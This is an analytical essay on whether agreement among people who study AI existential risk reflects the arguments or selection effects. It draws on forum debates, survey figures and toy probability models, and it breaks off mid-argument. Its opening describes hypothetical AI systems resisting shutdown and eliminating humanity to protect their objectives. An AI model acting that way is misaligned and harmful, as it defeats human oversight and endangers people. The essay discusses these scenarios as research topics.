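# Selection bias in the argument that those who studied AI risk most closely found it serious

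## The claim that study leads to concern, and the objection to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the people who have examined the arguments for it most closely think the risk is serious, and some of them hold that outsiders should worry more for that reason. This inference is the argument from close study. Its critics point out that these people chose the subject, often because it already troubled them, and that most of those who looked into it and were not worried have moved on to other things. How much their agreement should count therefore depends on how much of it came from studying the arguments.

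The arguments they study come in many versions. In a short one, from *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and that some goals might require destroying humanity. This could happen through misuse or through misalignment, a mismatch between the system's goals and human ones. Longer versions add reasons to expect a bad outcome. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system kinder. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective, so even a system with a harmless-sounding task would have a reason to resist shutdown. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas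 Carlini describes a possible result, in which a system works out that eliminating humanity is the best way to stop people from interfering with its objective. The argument also assumes that AI progress continues far enough, that developers fail to shape the system's goals, and that nobody notices in time. People dispute each of these steps, and no experiment tests them all together, which is one reason outsiders look at who believes the argument.

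### The argument in premises

Set out formally, the argument from close study is short.

1. Most people who have examined the arguments for AI catastrophe in depth find the risk serious.
2. Examining a question in depth tends to improve a person's judgement of it.
3. Therefore, the view of these people is evidence that the risk is serious.

A fairly complete version of it appeared in August 2025 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025). MacAskill had argued that altruists should work more on making the future good and less on ensuring that humanity survives. In support, he cited some low estimates of the danger, including a 1% chance of human extinction this century from a survey of superforecasters, people whose forecasts of world events were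 unusually accurate in past tournaments.

Seth Herd, who works full-time on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests), objected to the optimism. "The more people think seriously about this question, the more pessimistic they are," Herd wrote, adding that time on task matters more than anything else for success in any endeavour, and that the superforecasters had not put in the time. These claims are almost exactly the argument's two premises. Herd also said that people who study the question reach different estimates, but that nearly all of them put the chance of disaster far above 10%.

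A commenter with the username Arepo posted a reply the next morning that began "Citation needed on this point". Arepo argued that nobody knows how many people have engaged with the case for catastrophe and rejected it, because those people have much less incentive to promote their views. Arepo also named several organisations that work on AI safety without, as far as Arepo could tell from personal acquaintance, giving much credence to extinction. Will Aldred, a forecaster, disputed one of the examples, the UK's AI Security Institute, because people Aldred knew there put the chance of extinction well above 10%.

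Herd acknowledged this: "I don't have a nice clean citation. I don't think one exists." Herd's confidence rested on having looked at a great many individual opinions and surveys, and on the impression that people who argue for low risk rarely address the strong points of the opposing case. That impression may be right, but it is a judgment about the arguments, and an outsider who could check it would have little need for the argument from close study.

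The two also disagreed less than the tone of the thread suggests. Arepo granted that most people who have thought hard about the matter consider misaligned AI the most likely cause of human extinction this century, and said it was reasonable to believe that AI could do immense harm. But Arepo denied that serious thought leads people to high probabilities of extinction, at least outside certain circles. The first premise is much easier to defend if "serious" means "the largest of the extinction risks" than if it means "well over 10%", and anyone who appeals to agreement among people who have studied the risk closely should say which they mean.

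### Three groups that people run together

Understanding AI, having studied the arguments about its risks, and working on AI safety are different things, and plenty of people fit only one of these descriptions. Claims about who is worried tend to switch from one group to another. Herd, for example, makes a claim about people who "think seriously" about the question but supports it with a point about people who work in the field.

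Paul Graham, a programmer and co-founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, said roughly that AI risk is unusual because people who understand AI well worry about it more than people who understand it poorly. This remark can cause the same confusion. On LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, someone asked whether the remark was true and requested data.

Taken literally, Graham's remark is about technical understanding, and on that reading survey evidence counts against it. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In the same survey, as eWeek reported, 51% of the public but only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. These questions do not mention extinction, and a person can expect AI to do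 a lot of good while giving it a one-in-twenty chance of ending in disaster. But if the remark is about worry in general, the survey counts against it, because the experts were much less worried than the public.

Technical understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone has studied the risk arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The safety researchers in the sample knew slightly less than the others about the harder technical concepts. People who understand the technology well also disagree widely about the risk. Field cites the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 1%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

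A job in AI safety also does not show that its holder accepts the usual case for catastrophe. An early special issue of the Alignment Newsletter, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention*, summarised conversations with four researchers, including the newsletter's own writer, who were "relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk". Someone can also study the arguments for years without working in the field. The essay *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments …* is by a person who believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, then concluded that the philosophy behind the belief was wrong. This person should be counted among those who have studied the arguments, but a count of safety researchers would miss them.

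The replies on LessWrong show how hard it is to separate the groups using informal evidence. One commenter compared a survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, with a poll in which 12% of Americans expected the outcome to be extremely bad, and saw no great difference. But the figures aren't comparable, because the 5% is a probability that a typical researcher assigns and the 12% is the share of people who picked an answer. Another commenter knew AI researchers who were much readier than other people to support a moratorium on more capable systems. A third asked where these acquaintances came from. If someone meets AI researchers through LessWrong and everybody else through family, the difference in worry they notice may be due more to where they met these people than to knowledge of AI.

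The same discussion included a call for a control group of machine-learning researchers who had come to expect doom independently of LessWrong. Finding such researchers would show that the belief does not all come from one source, but it would not answer the objection about selection. A group chosen because its members expect doom leaves out everyone who looked at the same arguments and reached a different conclusion. The comparison needs people who examined the arguments for reasons unrelated to their prior opinion, and it must include them whatever they concluded.

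Eli Lifland, a forecaster, has published a ranking that keeps the groups separate. Aldred quoted it in the thread under MacAskill's post. To the extent that Lifland relies on other people's estimates of AI risk, he gives the most weight to people who have generally good judgement and have also spent a lot of time forecasting this particular risk. He gives less weight to AI experts who have good judgement but have not spent that time, and little to general surveys of AI experts, because he thinks most of them do not see thinking about very powerful AI as their job. This is the argument from close study with the added condition of good judgement.

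### Study, selection and deference

Suppose a town runs an evening class on household wiring, and nine of the twelve people who finish it think old wiring is a serious fire hazard. The class may have changed their minds by showing them scorched insulation. That would be a study effect, a change in a person's view that comes from examining the matter. Or the nine may have signed up because they had already smelled something odd behind the fuse box, while their unworried neighbours stayed at home or dropped out early. That would be a selection effect, a pattern in a group that comes from who is in it rather than from what happened to them there. A neighbour who never attended, but who rewires the house because the graduates think it wise, is practising deference, which means adopting a view because others who seem better placed hold it. That neighbour can't tell from the nine-in-twelve figure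 alone whether study or selection produced it.

Evidence that studying AI risk makes people more concerned would not show that the concern is justified, because study can change people's judgement without improving it. A class on wiring taught by an electrician with rewiring to sell would leave people more worried, whatever the state of the town's wiring. David Mathers, a superforecaster, raised this objection to Herd, who had suggested that alignment researchers get some protection from motivated reasoning because many of them belong to the rationalist community, a movement centred on LessWrong that prizes changing one's mind in response to evidence. Mathers answered that the community is also a small group with a strong sense of superiority to outsiders, that belief in high AI risk is fairly central to its identity, and that such groups are not known for weighing their central beliefs dispassionately.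 Mathers allowed that rationalists might be an exception, and reported having moved some way towards their view of AI risk, though to an estimate still far below 50%.

### The weak objection and the strong one

The weak form of the objection is that agreement among people who studied AI risk closely is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them thought the risk was serious before they began and some who disagreed have left the field. The strong form is that their agreement is no evidence at all, because selection would have produced it whether or not the risk was serious.

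Probability theory makes the difference exact. Write A for the agreement that an outsider observes and S for the hypothesis that the risk is serious. The weight of the evidence is the likelihood ratio,

P(A | S) / P(A | not S),

which compares how probable the agreement would be if the risk were serious with how probable it would be if it were not. The outsider multiplies their prior odds by this number. Take someone who starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and let the ratios be invented ones. If the agreement is four times as probable in a world where the risk is serious, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. If selection accounts for much of the agreement and the ratio is only 1.5, the result is about 14%. On the strong objection the ratio is exactly 1, and the outsider stays at 10%.

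A ratio of exactly 1 is a strong assumption, because it requires that the quality of the arguments make no difference to how many people remain convinced by them. Herd conceded that people who find AI frightening are the ones who enter the field, and that they are then prone to confirmation bias. But Herd argued that if they were wrong, a substantial number should be changing their minds once they had heard every argument for optimism. Similarly, even in a class made up of nervous homeowners, a few would presumably stop worrying if the wiring in every house proved sound.

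Few people defend the strong form outright. Noosphere89 (2025) comes close in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, arguing that selection is so strong and so hard to remove that an outsider can draw only very limited evidence from such debates. The post quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how uncommon beliefs in general gain followers. Trammell writes that if people chosen at random had to sit through all the arguments for such a belief, most would remain unpersuaded. Applied to AI risk, this is a testable prediction.

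The strong form of the objection may also discredit experts in other fields. The EA Forum post *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* responds to the suspicion that computer scientists worry about AI because it flatters them to think their own subject decides the fate of the world. The post asks whether the worry would be more convincing if it came from chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors, who have no such stake. It plainly would not be. Arepo offered to bet that in climate change, biological risk and several other fields, too, the people who enter are the most pessimistic and seldom leave when their pessimism fades. Arepo meant this to weaken the claim about AI, but few people would dismiss climate scientists' views just because they chose to study the climate.

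### What would tell the two apart

Both sides expect the people now working on AI risk to be worried, so another poll of them would settle very little. Knowing what the same people thought before they started would help more. If the nine worried graduates of the wiring class had filled in a questionnaire on the first evening, and only three of them had been worried then, selection into the class could not explain why the other six became worried.

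Even better evidence would come from people who did not seek the question out but were assigned it by an employer, a paid project or a lottery. If they begin with ordinary opinions and end up about as concerned as the volunteers, the strong objection fails, and so does most of the weak one. If they study for just as long and their opinions don't change, the volunteers mostly brought their concern with them. It would also matter whether people who start out alarmed become less concerned while people who start out dismissive become more so. One would expect both groups to move towards the same estimate if study improves judgement, and a teacher promoting a particular view would not usually produce that pattern.

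Herd's own test, watching for people who change their minds, works only with a list of everyone who began studying AI risk. Without one, seeing few people change their minds could mean that the arguments are good, or that the doubters left without telling anyone.

In a comment on Noosphere89's post, the LessWrong user Raemon described holding back for years from fully accepting the case for AI risk, suspecting that clever people could make a false conclusion sound convincing. Raemon's view shifted over about four years, after reading the critics and finding that they did not seem to understand or address the main points. This method avoids counting how many people accept the case. Noosphere89 agreed that poor criticism is some evidence, but thought selection still kept the total evidence small. Anyone with the patience can use Raemon's method, but it requires judging the arguments directly,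 and most people who defer to those who have studied the subject closely do so because they cannot or will not judge the arguments themselves.

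## Where selection enters: who starts, who stays and which arguments survive

A person who hears the case for AI catastrophe and ends up being cited by outsiders has passed several points where someone with a different opinion would probably have dropped out. Most of these points favour people who are worried about AI, though a few favour people who are not.

### Who begins

Entry selection happens when people already inclined to a view are more likely to begin studying the question. It acts on everyone who hears the argument in outline, and depends on how plausible they first find it. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, quotes a colleague's description of this effect in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). The colleague said that someone whose first reaction is that the chance can't be above one in a million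 probably won't spend years as a dissident in the field when they could do something else. This leaves the field more worried than the population it came from. If entry selection were the main cause of the field's agreement, newcomers would be about as worried in their first week as veterans are after ten years.

What people want to be true can also affect who enters the field. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* is an EA Forum post by a mathematician and computer scientist who had considered working in AI safety. The author already had skills that the economy rewards and the public respects, and lacked only "cosmic significance", which a career spent preventing extinction seemed to offer. This bias would favour people whose skills would matter more if AI risk were serious.

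The EA Forum writer who defended computer scientists against the charge of flattering themselves recalled that the early worriers were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists resisted the idea for longer. Nearly everyone the writer knew who was now especially worried had first expected to work on something else, such as poverty or factory farming. This counts against the simplest version of entry selection. But many of these people came through effective altruism, which attracts people willing to follow an argument to an unusual conclusion. A questionnaire about AI on their first day would have shown no worry about AI, but it would not have measured their existing taste for that sort of argument.

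The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit central to the field and known for its pessimism about AI, also began with the opposite view. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, says its founders wanted to bring about artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-like abilities, as fast as possible. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that it was dangerous only after some years of questioning the assumption that it would go well. The investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's first big donor, began giving because he thought its staff were optimistic about technology, and stopped within a few years because he decided they were too gloomy about humanity's prospects. Prior worry can't explain Yudkowsky's conclusion, though it may still explain why people who later read his work joined the field.

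### Friends, workshops and the Bay Area

Many people come to the subject through someone they know, or through a reading group or fellowship that a friend recommended. Those who enjoy the company tend to stay and the others tend to leave, whatever they think of the readings. This pushes opinion towards what the group already believes, which in AI safety circles is that the risk is serious. If this is happening, opinions would cluster by city and circle of friends more than by hours of study.

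Sempere observes that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area often raises people's estimates of the risk, and suspects that leaders there treat high estimates as a mark of rationality. He also took part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. He thinks that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods makes them receptive to strange ideas, true or false. He quotes a co-founder who had left CFAR as saying that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of frightening people about AI risk and perhaps recruiting them for projects like MIRI's. An ESPR instructor told him that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these problems. Bensinger, who attended CFAR workshops in 2013 and 2018, found neither dishonest, but thought the co-founder's story sounded realistic.

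Much of this is a change in people's beliefs rather than selection. If a workshop talks people into a belief, questionnaires before and after it would show an effect of study even if the arguments didn't cause the change. Bensinger has a more innocent explanation for the same rise. The idea of AI overthrowing humanity sounded like science fiction to him, and he needed time and people to discuss it with before he could weigh it properly. He also thinks the wider world exerts more social pressure against the idea than the community exerts in its favour. The two explanations imply different outcomes for people who later move away, since the effect of pressure should fade with distance and a better grasp of the arguments should mostly remain.

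### Hiring and funding

An organisation that exists to reduce AI risk has little reason to hire someone who thinks the risk is negligible, and a funder of such work has little reason to pay them. Hiring therefore removes low estimates from the professional field, and it may remove some very high ones too. Bensinger thought that by 2023 effective altruism rewarded people for "medium-sized" probabilities, large enough to justify the work but lower than MIRI's. He thought that around 2010 the movement had rewarded people for not worrying much, because talk of AI killing everyone sounded crankish and did nothing to reduce malaria or factory farming.

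If he is right, opinions should cluster around those of the main funders and shift when the funders change their minds. Bensinger's own example comes close to this. In its early write-ups, Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism, made a point of discussing milder risks, and people in the same circles later wrote about AI takeover much more plainly. Bensinger didn't think the evidence for takeover had obviously grown in the meantime, and he takes the change to mean that people used to understate their worry. An outsider might equally conclude that what people in the field say about the risk depends partly on what is respectable to say, and so give less weight to the present level of agreement.

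### Who leaves, and who says so

Exit selection happens when people who study AI risk and remain unconvinced leave the field, so they are no longer counted. The forecasters Sempere quotes worried that these people might include neuroscientists who doubt that adding more layers to a network will produce the relevant abilities, machine-learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect AI to be safe by default. Exit alone could make a group of entrants look more worried each year without anyone in it changing their mind. If this were happening, the people who left would be less worried when they left than those who stayed.

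*Three biases* describes how one person was lost to the field in this way. That person rewrote arguments for AI risk without words that ascribe agency to software, saying "pre-driven car" instead of "self-driving car", and found none that remained convincing. Whatever the test is worth, a poll of AI safety researchers would not include the person who ran it. Most people lost in this way don't write about it, and the poll would miss them too.

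Some of the most worried people may also leave the field. The defender of computer scientists recalled that many early readers of the arguments became anxious and despondent, and saw nothing useful they could do. People who conclude that the problem is hopeless have a reason to leave, and their departure would make the field look calmer. It is hard to say how many have done so, since they too tend to write few forum posts.

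Leaving the field and staying silent are separate filters. Someone who spends a month on the question, is unconvinced and goes back to their job has little reason to publish. Publishing criticism can also be unpleasant. Two researchers who published a critique of existential-risk research wrote that many effective altruists had responded to it on its merits, but that overall they had not received the warm welcome the community claims to give its critics.

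Worried people keep quiet as well. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger argues that machine-learning researchers who come to accept the danger seldom tell their colleagues, because the subject sounds weird and others may hear an attack on the field. Published opinion therefore leaves out people on both sides, and it is not known which group is larger. A confidential survey could reach both groups if they answered it.

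### Whose estimate gets quoted

Lists of estimates are also selective. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* includes figures of 35% from Eli Lifland, 50% from Holden Karnofsky on a related question, and over 90% from Yudkowsky. The post warns that its list wrongly makes it look as if everybody except Yudkowsky is at 50% or below. The list left out the other pessimists who came to mind because they were either not famous enough or had not published a number.

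It probably hides unworried people too. A commenter under Sempere's post noticed that hardly anybody gives an estimate of 0.1% or 0.001%, although the uncertainties ought to spread estimates across several orders of magnitude. The commenter suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule it out. Someone who finds the danger absurd also has little reason to estimate its probability. We would therefore expect published estimates to cluster at a few round numbers, with few very low ones.

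The estimates that remain are not independent. A staff member at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, whose own figure was about 5%, said they found the worried experts' arguments persuasive and then deferred to those experts "at a discount". That is a sensible way to form an opinion, but an outsider who treats the 5% as separate evidence from the experts' figures counts the experts' view more than once. The staff member added that discounting may encourage experts to state more extreme numbers, so that the discounted figures end up closer to what they believe. Another commenter agreed that this incentive could exist but didn't see it having an effect.

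### The selection of arguments

Researchers could avoid most of these filters by assigning the question to people who didn't choose it. But those people would still have to read the arguments in circulation, which have also been filtered.

Sempere makes this case in the same post, though he puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 10% and objects mainly to people who put it at 70% or 80%. He argues that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time producing convincing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. A reader who compares the two sets of arguments will find the case for danger more impressive whichever side is right.

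His fellow forecasters compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on rebutting it, so the defenders have a prepared answer to every common objection and can sincerely feel that they are winning. Sempere recalls taking a while to understand Aquinas's proofs of God's existence, and then to see why they fail. The forecasters admitted that the comparison doesn't show who is right, since biologists built up a similar stock of replies to creationists. It only weakens the inference from having answered one's critics to being correct.

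Sempere also describes how the imbalance can sustain itself. Some people who are very sure of the danger say that every newcomer rejects it for a different reason, and that they can win each one over in conversation. An experienced advocate who meets one amateur objection at a time will usually win, even if all the objections together would outweigh the advocate's case. The objections stay amateur because the people who hold them leave instead of developing them. One of the forecasters guessed that a sceptic questioned on the way out would have weak arguments, but might have much better ones if forced to work on them for years.

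The academic literature gives this some support. Yampolskiy, who is deeply worried about AI risk, surveyed the varieties of doubt about it in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), compared them with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggested ways to reduce them. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025) observed that criticism of the case for existential risk had appeared particularly in the popular media, and that scepticism had received limited rigorous treatment.

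### Bensinger's replies, and the missing institute

Bensinger wrote the longest replies under Sempere's post and reused parts of them three months later in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He thought selection effects were real but minor, and said that every widespread claim faces some. People presumably assert twelve-syllable sentences a little less often than eleven-syllable ones because they are more cumbersome, but nobody feels unable to judge a twelve-syllable sentence for that reason. Where both sides have had advocates for decades, he argued, selection usually means that a reader must spend some extra minutes looking up the missing arguments.

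Some counterarguments are easy to look up. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by the research group AI Impacts, prints counterarguments beside each argument. For example, one argument is that people are building powerful systems without understanding how they work, and the reply is that people have long used and improved biological products without deeply understanding those either.

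Bensinger's best point is about diminishing returns. Even if ten times as much effort went into finding reasons to worry, he argued, this would matter much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each side has 20 good arguments to find, and that each unit of effort has a 10% chance of turning up any argument still missing. After n units, a side can expect to have found

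20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

of them. With ten units of effort on one side and one on the other, readers see about 13 arguments against 2. With a hundred units and ten, they see nearly 20 against 13. The ratio of effort hasn't changed, but most of the imbalance has gone.

The calculation assumes that the same amount of effort is equally good at finding arguments on either side, but Bensinger's own account casts doubt on that. He thought people might have spent more total effort on arguments against the risk, but that this effort was shallower, like the effort that goes into winning an argument at the water cooler or writing a popular editorial. Such effort can repeat the same easy objections many times without uncovering the harder ones.

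Sempere replied by pointing to Bensinger's job title, "Research Communications". MIRI paid somebody to explain its views, and no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anybody to explain why MIRI was wrong. Bensinger answered with a long list he had written of reasons to worry less. Another commenter thought that one such post counted for little against everything else Bensinger and MIRI had published. Bensinger objected to comparing how much they had written on each side. He said that people who think a danger is very great will naturally write more about it than about reasons for hope, and that if readers discount them for it, no amount of evidence could ever convince those readers. He thought readers should look at how the writers came to their view, and said that MIRI had started out with every reason to be optimistic.

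This is a good defence of MIRI's honesty, but Sempere's argument didn't depend on MIRI being dishonest. As he said in the thread, nobody needs a conspiracy to explain why the Middle Ages produced so many proofs of God. A collection of arguments can be one-sided even if every author is sincere. He added that observations, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still sway him, and that he would discount only weaker, fuzzier arguments.

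Sempere has the stronger argument on the main point. People can look up arguments that somebody has written down, but his complaint is about arguments that nobody has stayed long enough to develop. Looking arguments up, like Raemon's method, also doesn't help people who defer. But Bensinger is right that the discount should be limited. An unwritten objection might be bad, and Sempere's complaint becomes weaker as good critics publish more.

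Believers in the risk can appeal to unseen arguments too. Another writer on the EA Forum argued that some of the best arguments for a high probability of catastrophe would explain how easily someone could build a dangerous system, and that responsible people keep such arguments to themselves. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check either these arguments or the ones that departed sceptics would have made. It would be odd to give weight to one set and not the other.

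### Selection in the other direction

Selection may also shape the calmer groups that worried specialists are compared with, though those making the comparison usually treat these groups as neutral. Under a 2023 EA Forum post about Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, one commenter suggested that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become AI safety experts. Another agreed that perhaps only people who put the risk above 1% bother to become safety researchers, but replied that this "cuts both ways", since forecasters who put it above 1% might already have left general forecasting for AI safety. The remaining forecasters would then be those who had never found the subject alarming.

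This is plausible for individuals, but it would take many departures to shift the group's typical estimate. If 101 forecasters are ranked from lowest estimate to highest, the median is the 51st. Adding back ten worried colleagues who had left, all at the top, would move the median only to the 56th place, which changes very little where estimates are tightly packed. Selection can have a much larger effect in a small field that recruits from a large population, because the field can fill all its posts from one end of the range. The forecasters' departures would matter more for an average, which a few very high estimates can pull up, or if those who left had known the most about AI. Tournament organisers could easily check for either effect by asking former participants what they think and where they work now.

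AI developers are probably more selected than forecasters. People who think advanced AI will kill everyone have an obvious reason not to build it, and optimists have an obvious reason to join. Bensinger considers selection among developers the most important selection effect. Outsiders would most naturally defer to machine-learning researchers, who greatly outnumber people working on existential risk and have social and financial incentives to say their work is safe or to avoid the subject. But some people take jobs in AI because they worry about it, and Sempere notes that people in the industry may already have absorbed the safety community's concerns, so it is hard to tell what they would have concluded just from working with the systems. Developers' opinions can't serve as an unselected baseline, and it isn't obvious how far to correct them or, at some companies, even in which direction.

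### Money, status and job security

A commenter on the Tetlock post also said that people in AI safety had "a giant financial and status incentive" to exaggerate the danger, and gave this as a reason the experts in Tetlock's study were more worried than the superforecasters. Another commenter objected that the study had recruited experts on AI in general, many of whom seemed to have thought about extinction hardly more than an average AI researcher, but later became less sure of this.

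Others disputed the claim itself. One wrote that becoming an AI safety researcher wouldn't make a list of the top thousand ways to get rich and famous. Someone replied that these researchers' job security and status still depended entirely on the risk being high. Another commenter thought this sort of explanation was too easy to vary, because AI developers profit from playing down the danger, and one could make the same accusation against anyone who works on nuclear war or climate change. Another thought the worry about status might be reasonable but the worry about job security made no sense, since people at AI-risk organisations have skills that many other employers want.

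The remark about getting rich is a good answer to the idea that money draws people into the field, at least for anyone who could have earned more elsewhere, but it does little to answer the idea that a career makes it hard to change one's mind. Someone who has spent ten years on AI risk, and whose friends and reputation come from it, would have a lot to lose by deciding that it had been a mistake, even with a better-paid job waiting. This would make exit selection weaker and the agreement stronger, because people who had privately begun to doubt would stay and still be counted among the worried.

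Incentive stories are indeed easy to vary, so they can't settle the direction of the bias without some idea of the size of each incentive, but the incentives don't necessarily cancel out. Developers can also gain by playing up the danger. Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made bold claims since the field's early days, partly because its core assumptions are vague and partly because the turmoil around AI tempts people to exploit it. People who exploit it gain from large claims of any kind, and a warning that a company's product might end the world is also a claim that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

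Better evidence would come from people whose income doesn't depend on the answer. If their jobs were keeping safety researchers worried, those who left the field should have become less worried, although they may have had doubts already. A forecaster who is paid the same whatever number they give has no financial stake in the answer, but may still care what other forecasters will think of their forecast.

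## How much agreement selection alone can produce

Selection alone can turn a small minority of a population into a large majority of a field. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 100 already think AI risk is serious. If 40% of them go on to study the question closely, but only 2% of the 900 doubters do, the field will have 40 believers and 18 doubters, so 69% of those who studied the risk will think it is serious.

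If studying changes nobody's mind, 40 of the 58 students (69%) think the risk is serious, compared with 10% of the whole population. A poll of the students would therefore find a majority even though the arguments had contributed nothing to it.

Now suppose the arguments convert half of the doubters who study them. Believers would then make up 49 of the 58 people, or 84%. If the arguments instead converted nobody and two-thirds of those doubters left the field, believers would make up 40 of the remaining 46, or 87%. Agreement would be slightly higher in the second case, even though study had persuaded no one.

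Even if study made people less worried, most students could still think the risk is serious. If a quarter of the believers change their minds and none of the doubters do, 30 of the 58 students (52%) still think the risk is serious, far above the 10% in the population.

These cases come apart if someone assigns all 1,000 people to study the question and counts every one of them afterwards.

| What happens | Worried, among those still in the field | Worried, if all 1,000 had to study | Converts among the 18 initial doubters |
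|---|---|---|---|
| Study changes nobody | 40 of 58 (69%) | 10% | 0 |
| Study converts half the doubters | 49 of 58 (84%) | 55% | 9 |
| Study changes nobody, and two-thirds of the unconvinced leave | 40 of 46 (87%) | 10% | 0 |
| Study talks a quarter of the believers out of their view | 30 of 58 (52%) | 7.5% | 0 |

Selection can also hide a large effect of studying. Converting half the doubters adds 45 points to the share of worried people when everyone studies, but only 15 points among the volunteers, because far fewer of them were doubters. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, describe a similar problem in education. Studies of students within colleges found that scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, hardly predicted who would graduate. When researchers also modelled who applied, who got in and who attended, the scores predicted graduation well. So if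 AI safety veterans were only a little more worried than newcomers, that wouldn't show that the arguments are weak.

### Following the doubters

Few people could assign a thousand others to years of study, but following the 18 initial doubters would be much easier. If nine of them end up worried, selection at entry can't explain their change of mind. If none do, the field's majority came from something other than doubters changing their minds.

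To detect exit selection, the researcher would have to stay in touch with people who leave the field. If two-thirds of the unconvinced drop out, 12 of the 18 doubters are gone before anyone polls the field, and those 12 are the evidence that exit selection occurred. The researcher would also have to follow the 40 believers to notice that ten of them had stopped worrying.

Winship and Mare explain that measuring the same people repeatedly removes the effect of any unmeasured trait that stays constant, such as a taste for strange arguments. The trait affects a person's answers equally before and after study, so it cancels out when the researcher looks only at the change. The method fails if the trait is changing. Someone whose worry had been growing for months might join a reading group because of it, and would probably have become more worried even without the readings.

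The 18 doubters who studied the question are also unusual, since 98% of doubters never did. They may have been more open to persuasion than the rest, but the 55% in the table assumes they were not.

### A formula for the filter

Let p be the true share of believers in the population that a group draws on, and let k be how many times as likely a believer is as a doubter to enter the group. The share of believers an outsider will observe in the group is then

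s = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

In the invented population, p is 0.1 and k is 20 (40% divided by 2%), so believers make up 2/2.9, or 69%, of the students. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because selection multiplies them by k. The ratio of believers to doubters is 1 to 9 in the population and 20 to 9 among the students.

The effects of successive filters multiply. If two-thirds of the unconvinced leave and no believers do, a believer is three times as likely as a doubter to stay. That triples k to 60 and turns an initial 10% of believers into the 87% in the table (odds of 60 to 9). If taking the argument seriously enough to read about it, joining a reading group and getting a job each favoured believers by only three to one, the combined k would be 27, and 10% would become 75%.

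The formula also gives how strong selection would have to be to explain all of the agreement. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) develops a similar measure for studies of cause and effect, based on the overall strength of selection needed to explain away a result. Suppose that 90% of a field thinks the risk is serious. If 10% of the people who might have entered the field thought so beforehand, k would have to be 81 for selection alone to produce that majority. If 30% did, k would have to be 21, and if half did, 9. Anyone who says that selection explains the agreement is therefore making a claim about how common worry was among potential entrants, who may have been quite unlike the general public.

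To work back from the observed share to the true one, turn the formula round:

p = s / (k − s(k − 1)).

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated the possible size of non-response bias in a January 2024 comment on the EA Forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He was responding to a critic's concern about this bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. He assumed that 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad, and that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. He estimated that the true share would then be roughly 20%. The exact calculation is 0.4/2.2, or about 18%.

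Christiano thought a factor of three was implausibly large, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and gave people little reason to accept or decline based on their views on risk. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. If opinion had an effect of that size, in either direction, the true figure would be between about 31% and 50%.

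This reasoning is sensible for a survey but not for a field, because answering a questionnaire takes a quarter of an hour, while joining a field can take years, and people know what the field is about before they join. Someone who suspects the town's water is unsafe may be only slightly more likely than a neighbour to answer a general survey about the town, but is surely many times more likely to spend the winter reading water-quality reports.

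Demographic differences are also much easier to measure than differences of opinion. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, reports in the *FAQ* on its methods that women responded at about 66% of the base rate. Since they made up around a tenth of the researchers, they gave a little under 7% of the answers. Even if their opinions differed from men's by 30 percentage points, their lower response rate would move the overall result by only about one point. Grace's team could look up the sex of people who never replied, but not their views on extinction.

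Comparing neighbouring groups doesn't supply the missing k either. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that, in old predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the typical person working on artificial general intelligence expected it about two decades sooner than the typical AI researcher outside that area. AI Impacts took this as evidence of selection bias. Selection may well have caused the gap, since people who think a goal is close have more reason to work towards it, but working on the problem could also have changed their expectations.

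### What one more worried student is worth

We can use the invented population to calculate a likelihood ratio, this time comparing good arguments with bad ones. We assume that nine of the 18 doubters who study the arguments are convinced if the arguments are good, and two if they are bad, because some people come to believe even bad arguments after reading enough of them.

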